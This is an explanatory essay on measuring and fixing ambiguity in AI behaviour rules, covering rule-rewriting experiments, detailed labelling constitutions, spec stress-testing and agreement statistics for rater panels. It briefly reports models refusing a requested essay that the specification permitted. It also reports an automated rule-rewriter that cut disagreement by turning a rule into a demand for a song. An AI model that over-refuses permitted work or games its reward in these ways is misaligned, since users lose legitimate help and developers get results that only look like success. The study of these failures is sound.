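Most instructions helped, but no single one was best for every rule, and a few made matters slightly worse. Narrowing the set of permitted readings can raise entropy, although the paper argues that it can't. If nineteen readers permit something and one forbids it, the entropy is 0.29 bits, but an instruction that leaves only the dissenter and one other reader raises it to 1 bit. The prompts with an instruction also warned the judge that many rules contain ambiguities, and the prompt without one didn't,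 so some of the improvement may come from the warning.

In scenarios where "Narrow" and "Broad" produced opposite verdicts, the models' uninstructed answers mostly matched "Broad", so leaving the instruction out also favours one reading. A developer who wants the confidentiality exception read strictly should say so to both the raters and any judge model. In case B, a broad reader would probably ask what protects the passengers, while a narrow reader would probably ask whether telling the company is strictly "needed".

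### Revising the text automatically

For the other remedy, He and colleagues had a small language model rewrite rules until different readings led to the same verdict. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, now served as all twelve interpreters, given each reading instruction in turn. The team again picked the five rules with the highest entropy, and none of them were among the previous five.

In the simpler method, the rewriting model saw three conversations that had split the interpreters and proposed ten revisions. The program kept the one with the lowest entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. The other method trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, with the reward

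reward = 0.8 × (1 − mean entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

where the edit distance runs from 0 for an unchanged text to 1 for a completely different one. These are the best revisions that also passed a human check, with their entropy on 5,000 conversations that the team had kept out of the revision process:

| Original: the reply must... | Revised: the reply must... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
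| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, property and similar rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
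| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The average fell from 0.34 to 0.04, a large reduction for such small edits. But the first three revisions replace a duty with a prohibition. A soup recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule and clearly satisfies the new one. Most conversations are also unrelated to torture, so this change alone may explain most of the fall.

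Seven people compared each revision with the original and scored it 1 if the meaning had mostly survived, −1 if it had changed significantly and 0 if they were unsure. A revision passed if most of them gave it a 1. All the revisions from the model trained on all five rules together passed, with average scores from 0.43 (for the torture rule) to 1. The simpler method produced a passing revision for only one rule. It turned "minimise long-term risks for humanity" into a demand that every reply include an original song or rhyme teaching positive behaviour. Interpreters would have little to disagree about under that revision, because anybody can tell whether a reply contains a song.

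The edit penalty only mildly discourages this. A complete rewrite lowers the reward by at most 0.2, while removing all the disagreement from a scenario with an entropy of 0.9 raises it by 0.72. He and colleagues conclude that a person has to review the result, and they concede that consistent verdicts need not match what the rulemaker intended. The test used new conversations but the same twelve simulated readers that had guided the revisions, so the low entropies don't show that different models, let alone people, would agree under the new wording.

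### From a paragraph to 300 lines

A developer can also keep the general rule and add detail beneath it. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents that they call constitutions. The harassment constitution has over 300 lines and sets out required elements, the order in which to check them, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples.

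Six models labelled WildChat conversations under both kinds of definition, marking harmful intent and harmful content separately. The table gives disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations, for three of the twelve pairings of a frontier model or GPT-5.4 Mini with a harassment or hate speech label:

| Model and label | Paragraph | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, harassing intent | 22.9 | 0.4 |
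| GPT-5.4, harassing content | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hateful content | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The first row shows the 57-fold reduction reported in the paper's abstract, while the last row shows a reduction of less than a third, which is well within its margin of error.

Part of the improvement may come from a narrower definition rather than a clearer one. Under the harassment constitution, a model should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and in some comparisons only 16 conversations counted as harassment. Models that flag almost nothing will rarely disagree, even if the definition is unclear. A chance-corrected measure, such as kappa, would help separate the two effects.

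People had more trouble than models with the long documents. On 392 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts for testing models, three human raters were not unanimous about non-violent crime in 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for three models given the same constitution. The gap was much smaller for harassment (4.3% against 3.8%). In about a hundred requests like one for a free copy of a copyrighted film, three of the four available raters saw no crime, although the text explicitly lists piracy. Expanding the confidentiality exception to several pages may therefore make the rule easier for a team's judge model to apply but harder for its human panel.

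The three frontier models still had 191 disagreements when given the long documents. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and judged most of the cases ambiguous. Typically, the models cited real but different provisions. In some conversations, for instance, a slur appeared in an educational context, and one provision prohibited the word while another made an exception for the context. The reviewers could settle such cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The constitutions include an instruction about how cautiously to flag, but the models interpreted that differently too.

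### Using disagreement to find faults

Developers can look for faults in a rule before they have any labels. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and being honest about business risks. They had twelve models answer each request and another model score each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores for each value, and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement on that request.

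The team then asked three judge models whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. They focused on requests where the judges faulted all five models, because the specification may leave no acceptable answer to them. These made up 1.1 per cent of random requests and 5.1 per cent of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within the second group, the rate rose from 0.7 per cent where disagreement was lowest to 9.7 per cent where it was highest.

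So disagreement is a useful way to choose what to read first, though even in the highest band the judges faulted all five models on fewer than one request in ten. Reading the flagged requests turned up different faults:

- *Contradictions.* On some risky research questions, answering broke the safety restrictions and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.
- *Unclear terms.* The specification asks for an "objective point of view" on subjects, such as charging poorer regions different prices, where people dispute what objectivity would mean.
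- *Gaps.* When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon, every model refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and some didn't, and the specification gave no reason to prefer either.

The judges didn't agree with each other very consistently (kappa = 0.42). Two of them split over a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One saw no false statement in it, while the other thought the omission was inaccurate. They disagreed about what "factual" requires. A drafter who knows which answer the company wants could settle that in one sentence.

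### Who may settle the dispute?

That condition leads to the most serious objection to clarifying. Two of the six raters who still refuse in case B think the danger is too remote to justify a man losing his job. If a drafter adds a line that permits the disclosure, they will lose an argument about values through an edit to a definition. It is already hard for outsiders to check how the companies draft their rules. The Civitas Institute notes that AI labs write their constitutions in private and enforce them without third-party oversight, although the public can read the finished documents.

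If the text stays ambiguous, the assistant still makes a choice whenever a bus company asks, and nobody has to defend it. A revision at least lets people read and criticise the decision. That is a good reason to let the developer revise the rule, but not to let the testers or an entropy-minimising program do it. Berlin and Swanda have a person accept or reject every proposed edit. Where their older documents contradicted each other, the team debated the point and recorded a ruling. For an amended rule, the record should also name the contested cases that the revision decides and the reading it rejects.

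Clarifying a rule needs less justification when its owner already has an answer that isn't clear from the text. All five people who wrote the confidentiality exception would permit the disclosure in case B, while the public split eleven to nine. The drafters could revise the exception to state their existing decision. If they had also been split, they would first have to decide whether to permit the disclosure.

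### Agreement on the wrong reading

A revised rule can also produce agreement on an unintended answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all the OpenAI models refused, so the request showed little disagreement. But the judges found that refusing broke the specification, which tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Perhaps refusing is right and the specification is wrong, but a search for disagreement would have missed the conflict either way.

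The first version of the harassment constitution had a similar fault. It excluded political criticism of public figures, and a model that followed it missed 26 requests that the human labels counted as harassment. In 17 of them, the user wanted invented defamatory material about a named politician. All four human raters had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. More precise wording would only have made models miss these requests more consistently. Later revisions raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65, but a model following them still missed 48 per cent of the harassment.

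Comparing models from different companies helps because models from one family share biases, but models trained on similar text may still misread the rule in the same way. A better safeguard is a set of cases whose answers the owner fixes in advance. For example, if the new exception no longer lets the dispatcher have the address of someone who has overdosed, the drafter should reject it even if the judges agree.

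### Leaving words open on purpose

Some drafters choose a word like "serious" because they can't list every harm that should count. Hart called uncertainty at the borderline "the price to be paid" for general terms, in a passage quoted by *Causal Artificial Intelligence in Legal Language Processing*. In return, general terms give some protection against cases that nobody foresaw. *Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning* points out that higher courts and social change can also alter the accepted interpretation of a rule, so a system tied to one reading soon needs maintenance. And a precise boundary is easier to evade. For example, someone who wants a user's address can learn exactly which emergency to invent.

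He and colleagues accept that ambiguity sometimes reflects a legitimate trade-off. But open wording gives discretion to whoever applies it. American courts sometimes strike down vague laws for this reason, as the Supreme Court did in *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971) with an ordinance against "annoying" assemblies. Legal systems also limit this discretion through precedent, published reasons and appeals. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI rules need similar safeguards to be applied consistently. An assistant answering the bus company has none of these unless the developer builds them, for example by sending contested requests to a reviewer whose decisions bind later cases.

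Open wording is easiest to defend when the drafters chose it knowingly, the cases it leaves unsettled are rare or very varied, and someone is available to decide them. In that case, the testers should record that the contested label is intended. If the same kind of request keeps arriving and raters keep having trouble with the same word, the developer should probably clarify it.

### Rewriting the exception once

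Suppose the developer decides that "serious harm" is too loose and changes the exception to "unless this is needed to prevent serious and imminent physical harm to someone". Without new votes, the testers can only predict what this will do:

| Case | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: dispatcher, overdose | still permitted | An overdose is serious, physical and happening now |
| B: bus company, four beers, shift in an hour | still contested | A crash is physical harm, but is it imminent? |
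| C: worried sister | probably settled as not permitted | Her worry alone doesn't show that anyone faces physical danger |
| D: marketing firm | still not permitted | Nobody is in danger |
| E: pharmacist, allergies | probably fewer permissions under the exception | A routine question doesn't show an imminent reaction |

The new wording resolves the disagreement in the sister's case, where some raters may have counted distress as serious harm. In the bus company's case, it creates a new dispute. One rater may call a shift that starts in an hour imminent because the company has little time to act, while another may say that nothing is imminent until the driver has the keys. If the driver has told the assistant that he drinks before most shifts, and his next one is on Monday, the exception probably no longer applies, even though Monday's passengers face the same danger.

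The rewrite also doesn't address the objection from the three raters who refused because the company can test its own drivers. They relied on the word "needed", which the rewrite keeps. The developer fixed the part of the sentence that was easiest to make precise, but most of the raters who explained their refusals cited a different part.

The new wording has also changed the rule. Suppose a user tells the assistant that he is about to empty his elderly mother's savings account. Under the earlier wording, a rater could call this serious harm and let the assistant warn her. The word "physical" now excludes it. All five drafters had also wanted the bus company to know about the driver, and "imminent" gives a reader a new reason to refuse. If the drafters meant only to explain what they had already written, they should restore the broader wording and try again. If they meant to narrow the exception,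 they should describe the change as a second amendment.

In either case, the fourteen-to-six vote applies to the earlier wording, and the testers keep it on record for that wording. They collect new judgements on every case under the new wording, including the dispatcher and the marketing firm, because an edit can change the judgement on cases that everyone thought were settled. They also need new answers from the models. They should add some new cases too, because the drafter revised the exception with these five in mind, and wording that handles them well may still fail on other requests.

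## How should disagreement be reported?

A developer deciding whether to keep the confidentiality exception will want to know whether people agree about what it means. On cases A to D, the amendment lowered pairwise agreement among the raters but raised Krippendorff's alpha, another standard measure of agreement.

### Three measures of agreement

*Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two raters picked at random from the panel give the same verdict on a case. Twenty raters form 190 pairs. In case B under the new version, the raters split 11 to 9, so 11 × 9 = 99 pairs disagree and the other 48 per cent agree. Average pairwise agreement over the four cases is 90 per cent under the old version and 73 per cent under the new one.

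Raters would sometimes agree even if they ignored the cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this when there are two raters:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Suppose there are four cases, and under the new version rater 1 permits disclosure in cases A and B, while rater 2 permits it only in case A. They agree on three of the four cases, so pₒ is 0.75. pₑ is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.5. Under the old version, rater 1 permits disclosure in no cases, and rater 2 again permits it only in case A. They still agree on three cases, but pₑ is now 0 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, and kappa is 0.

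Kappa is 0 whenever one rater always gives the same answer and the other doesn't. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of exactly 0.000 for this reason, on tasks where the two raters mostly agreed.

*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of raters and allows for missing answers:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement we would expect if someone shuffled all the verdicts across all the cases. For two possible answers, *RedactionBench* (2026) gives these formulas:

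Dₒ = (1/n) Σ 2aᵤbᵤ / (mᵤ − 1)

Dₑ = 2ab / (n(n − 1))

Case u received verdicts from mᵤ raters, of whom aᵤ answered "permitted" and bᵤ answered "not permitted". The totals of mᵤ, aᵤ and bᵤ over all cases are n, a and b. If every case has the same number of raters, the observed disagreement Dₒ is 1 minus the average pairwise agreement.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| "Permitted" votes | 4 of 80 | 36 of 80 |
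| Pairwise agreement | 90% | 73% |
| Dₒ | 0.097 | 0.266 |
| Dₑ | 2 × 4 × 76 / (80 × 79) = 0.096 | 2 × 36 × 44 / (80 × 79) = 0.501 |
| α | −0.01 | 0.47 |

### Why one coefficient can mislead

Nearly all the old verdicts were "not permitted", so shuffling them would produce hardly any disagreement. The raters disagreed about as rarely, so alpha is close to zero. The new verdicts are almost evenly divided, so shuffling them would make about half the pairs disagree, and the raters disagreed much less often than that.

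Alpha measures how well the verdicts distinguish the cases. The old rule forbade disclosure in all four cases, so raters had no reason to distinguish them, and the alpha of −0.01 is not an error. But a reader who saw only that number would think the panel had been guessing.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it is common. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, one set of ratings had a kappa of −0.11 even though the raters agreed exactly on 78.6 per cent of items and were never more than a point apart. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two raters agreed more often about whether texts concerned race (92.6 per cent) than about whether they concerned age (90.6 per cent), but kappa was lower for race (0.784) than for age (0.812). On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, agreement was therefore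 "almost perfect" for age but only "substantial" for race.

Other coefficients treat chance differently. PABAK assumes that two raters would agree by chance half the time, however the votes are split. Gwet's AC1 assumes less chance agreement when one answer dominates. On the four cases, PABAK falls from 0.81 to 0.47 and AC1 from 0.89 to 0.47, so by both measures the amendment reduced agreement. A developer who wanted to call the exception a clarification could quote alpha and leave out the others. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reviews the dispute over these coefficients and warns against picking one after seeing which gives the most favourable result, since they measure different things. Testers should choose a coefficient in advance and report the pairwise agreement beside it.

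Fixed thresholds have the same problem. Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as a threshold for reliability, and the new version's alpha of 0.47 is below it. Adding four easy cases, two with the dispatcher's votes and two with the marketing firm's, raises alpha to 0.68, so the panel passes even though nobody has changed their mind about the bus company. On the two contested cases alone, alpha is 0.04. Well-known datasets of subjective judgements would also fall below the threshold. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) lists alphas of 0.24 for chatbot safety, 0.27 for toxicity and 0.44 for politeness.

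Raters can have a high agreement coefficient and still be wrong. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues treat high agreement combined with low accuracy as a sign that moderators share a misunderstanding of the policy.

### What to publish for each case

For each case, testers should publish the full description that raters saw, the exact text of each version of the rule, and the number of votes for each answer under each version. They should count "unsure", "both are defensible" and blank answers separately. Beside the votes, they should include a tally of raters' reasons, grouped by the words of the rule that raters relied on. If anyone changed an answer after a correction, testers should keep the first count in the record beside the later one.

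Blank answers are easy to mishandle. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three people annotated 1,677 sentences of *The Old Man and the Sea* for emotion. The second rater marked an emotion in only 184 of them. When the researchers counted the blanks as "no emotion", this rater's agreement with the other two was about 0.08 (an F1 score averaged over eight emotions). On the 184 sentences alone, it was between 0.38 and 0.39.

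Part of that rise comes from the choice of sentences, because the other two raters also agreed more on those 184 (0.49, against 0.38 on the whole book). Still, a blank answer doesn't record a verdict, and counting it as one can change the results. If five of the fourteen refusals in the sister's case were skipped questions, the share for "permitted" would be 6 of 15, or 0.40, instead of 0.30.

### What to publish about the panel

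Testers should also report how many answers each rater gave, along with the number of raters. The summary card for the Hemingway data lists "3 expert annotators", which is true but doesn't show that one of them left most of the book blank.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, give a fuller account of a panel that judged how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. They recruited people through the platform Prolific, with 23 to 25 from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person judged about 50 images and earned $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average. Raters could answer "Unsure", and the paper prints the instructions and the form. The main results leave out people who failed attention checks, but their answers are in the published data, so other researchers can check whether removing them mattered.

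The study's images already had labels from raters trained in safety policy, but the researchers had no demographic details for those raters. When the two panels differed, they therefore couldn't tell whether training or background was responsible. Testers who use trained reviewers for an amended rule should describe those reviewers as fully as they describe reviewers from the public.

Unlike an ordinary dataset, a panel record for an amended rule also needs to state whether each rater saw one version or both (and in which order), and how often raters changed their answers when the text stayed the same.

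### Agreement within and between groups

In case B, a single share pooled across bus drivers and passengers would hide the conflict between the two groups. 6 of 20 drivers and 16 of 20 passengers would permit disclosure. Two drivers picked at random agree 56 per cent of the time and two passengers 66 per cent, but a driver and a passenger agree only 38 per cent of the time.

Rastogi and colleagues make this comparison with the *group association index*, which divides the chance-corrected agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Generation Z raters scored 1.04 overall, but Black Generation Z raters scored 1.39, so a broad category can hide a more cohesive subgroup. Testers should report both agreement values next to the ratio, because the ratio is meaningless when both are close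 to zero, as they would be under the old confidentiality rule.

Splitting a panel this finely leaves very few people in each group. Each image in that study had roughly one rater from each of the 30 combinations. The index is reliable enough as an average over 1,000 images, but for any single image, the view of Black Generation Z women would be based on only one woman's answer.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) shows how group-level reporting can change a conclusion. The researchers found only eight safety datasets that recorded both demographic and geographic details about raters. In six of them, a rater's cultural zone helped to predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics, although it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by less than 5 per cent on average.

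They then sorted raters' countries into four groups, using two scales from the World Values Survey (traditional to secular values, and survival to self-expression). An item counted as culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe. In the four datasets with the most usable items, 10.9 to 13.9 per cent of those items were culturally sensitive. One example is an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did, so a majority vote would have labelled it inoffensive.

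The estimate depends on several choices. For most of the datasets with a rating scale, any rating above "completely safe" counted as unsafe. A stricter probability threshold lowers the estimate to about 3 per cent. The estimate is a share of all items, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a share of unsafe ones.

To limit the effect of small groups, Saakyan and colleagues ignored any group with fewer than three votes on an item, and calculated the probability that most of the group would call the item unsafe instead of using the raw share. Three votes is still very few. With two groups of three raters, two "unsafe" votes in one group and none in the other are enough to flag an item. If the groups had identical views and every rater had a 30 per cent chance of answering "unsafe", I calculate that this method would flag 17 per cent of items. The four large datasets averaged 26 to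 52 raters per item, so chance should matter less there. Testers can check their data by shuffling the raters between groups and counting how many items still appear to divide the groups.

### Reporting model results

An overall score for a model depends on how many easy cases the test contains, so testers should report three kinds of case separately. One simple rule is to call a case clear under a version if at least 17 of the 20 raters give the same verdict. A *clearly changed* case has opposite clear verdicts under the two versions, and a *clearly unchanged* case has the same one. The bus company and the sister are contested under the new version. (Testers should fix this cutoff in advance too.) The three invented models then look like this:

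| Model | Clearly changed (A): correct runs | Clearly unchanged (D): correct runs | Contested (B, C): Manhattan distance | Contested (B, C): runs with the model's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 100% |
| Y | 90% | 95% | 0.10 | 63% |
| Z | 10% | 100% | 0.75 | 95% |

X and Z have the same distance on the contested cases, but X has learned the exception and Z hasn't. Testers should print the human ceiling next to the distance and, if a judge model scored the responses, attach its Judge Card.

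Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, found that scoring agreed and disputed questions separately can change which model looks best. They tested models on five questions about 300 TikTok posts. On whether a post was political, where people mostly agreed, the largest Qwen 2.5 VL model beat the medium-sized one (F1 of 0.95 against 0.83). On whether a post was intolerant, where people often disagreed, the medium-sized model was closer to the human votes (squared-error score of 0.12 against 0.20, where lower is better). The largest model was still closest on the other two disputed questions. They sorted whole questions by agreement, with a cutoff at an alpha of 0.667, so posts that split the raters could still fall in the "agreement" group. For an amended rule, it is better to sort individual cases by agreement.

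Every score also needs an interval that allows for the choice of both raters and cases. Testers can get one by *bootstrapping*:

1. Draw 200 cases at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Draw 20 raters from the 20 in the same way.
3. Keep each drawn rater's answers to all the drawn cases, under both versions, and recalculate the score.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

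Drawing whole raters matters because a person who reads "needed" strictly will refuse permission in dozens of cases. Suppose the raters' personal rates of answering "permitted" have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 20 raters, this variation alone gives the panel's average a standard error of 0.034, however many cases they judge. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of at most 0.008.

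Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect in simulations built from real ratings. They compared a model that matched the raters with a copy in which 30 per cent of the answers had random errors, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably. For social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, 500 ratings seemed enough to compare the models on majority accuracy. When the simulation tracked who had rated each batch, the comparison needed 2,500. Testers can track raters this way only if each rater has a permanent code in the data.

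### More cases or more raters?

Testers who can collect 4,000 judgements per version could have 20 raters label each of 200 cases, or five raters label each of 800. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that the better choice depends on how the model is scored. If testers only compare the model with the majority vote, adding cases helps more than adding raters. If they compare it with the whole spread of votes, adding raters helps more, and the usual three to five per case are often too few. The underlying study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), found that 1,000 judgements or fewer were enough on at least one measure in every dataset tested, nearly always with more than ten raters per case.

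That total applies only to whichever measure did best. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the smallest sufficient number of ratings for mean absolute error ranged from 200 in one dataset to 10,000 in another. In the 2026 simulations, when only 20 per cent of the answers had errors, majority accuracy could not distinguish the two models on a set of chatbot conversations even with 50,000 ratings. Mean absolute error could distinguish them with 2,500 ratings, from 100 raters for each of 25 conversations.

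I would not test an amended rule on only 25 cases. The simulations spread errors at random, so almost any small sample of conversations would reveal them. But a model that has not learned the confidentiality exception makes errors only where the exception applies, and 25 cases may include very few of those conversations.

Adding more raters won't remove a real split. In simulations of image labelling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) found that agreement scores improved little beyond six to eight raters, and that two opposing camps of similar size lowered the score even in larger panels.

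A reasonable compromise is to divide the budget unevenly, though nobody seems to have tested this on an amended rule. For example, 400 cases that look clear could have five raters each and 100 that look contested could have 20 each, which also adds up to 4,000 ratings. Five raters will still miss some contested cases, so the report should give the number of raters for every case.

### An example report

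This report on the confidentiality rule uses the panel's first count and invented details throughout:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Old: no disclosure of what a user has said. New: adds "unless this is needed to prevent serious harm to someone" |
| Panel | 20 members of the public, recruited online, no policy training, £15 an hour; all judged both versions, in random order |
| Question | "Does this rule permit the assistant to disclose?" Raters applied the rule, whatever they thought of it |
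| "Permitted" votes, old → new | A: 2 → 19; B: 1 → 11; C: 1 → 6; D: 0 → 0 (20 raters per case, no blanks) |
| Status | A clearly changed; D clearly unchanged; B and C contested |
| Reasons for the 9 refusals in B | "Needed" 3; job against risk 2; missing facts 2; misread question 1; wrong version 1. After corrections and added facts, B is 14 to 6; A, C and D not yet rechecked |
| Agreement, old → new | Pairwise 90% → 73%; alpha −0.01 → 0.47 |
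| Repeat consistency | Raters changed 10% of answers on contested cases when the text stayed the same |
| Other groups, case B | Drivers 6 of 20 "permitted"; passengers 16 of 20 |
| Model X, new version, 100 runs per case | A: 100% correct; D: 100% correct; always discloses in B and never in C |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for the "permitted" share, from the choice of raters only: B 0.33 to 0.77, C 0.10 to 0.50. No interval across cases, because the testers picked these four by hand |
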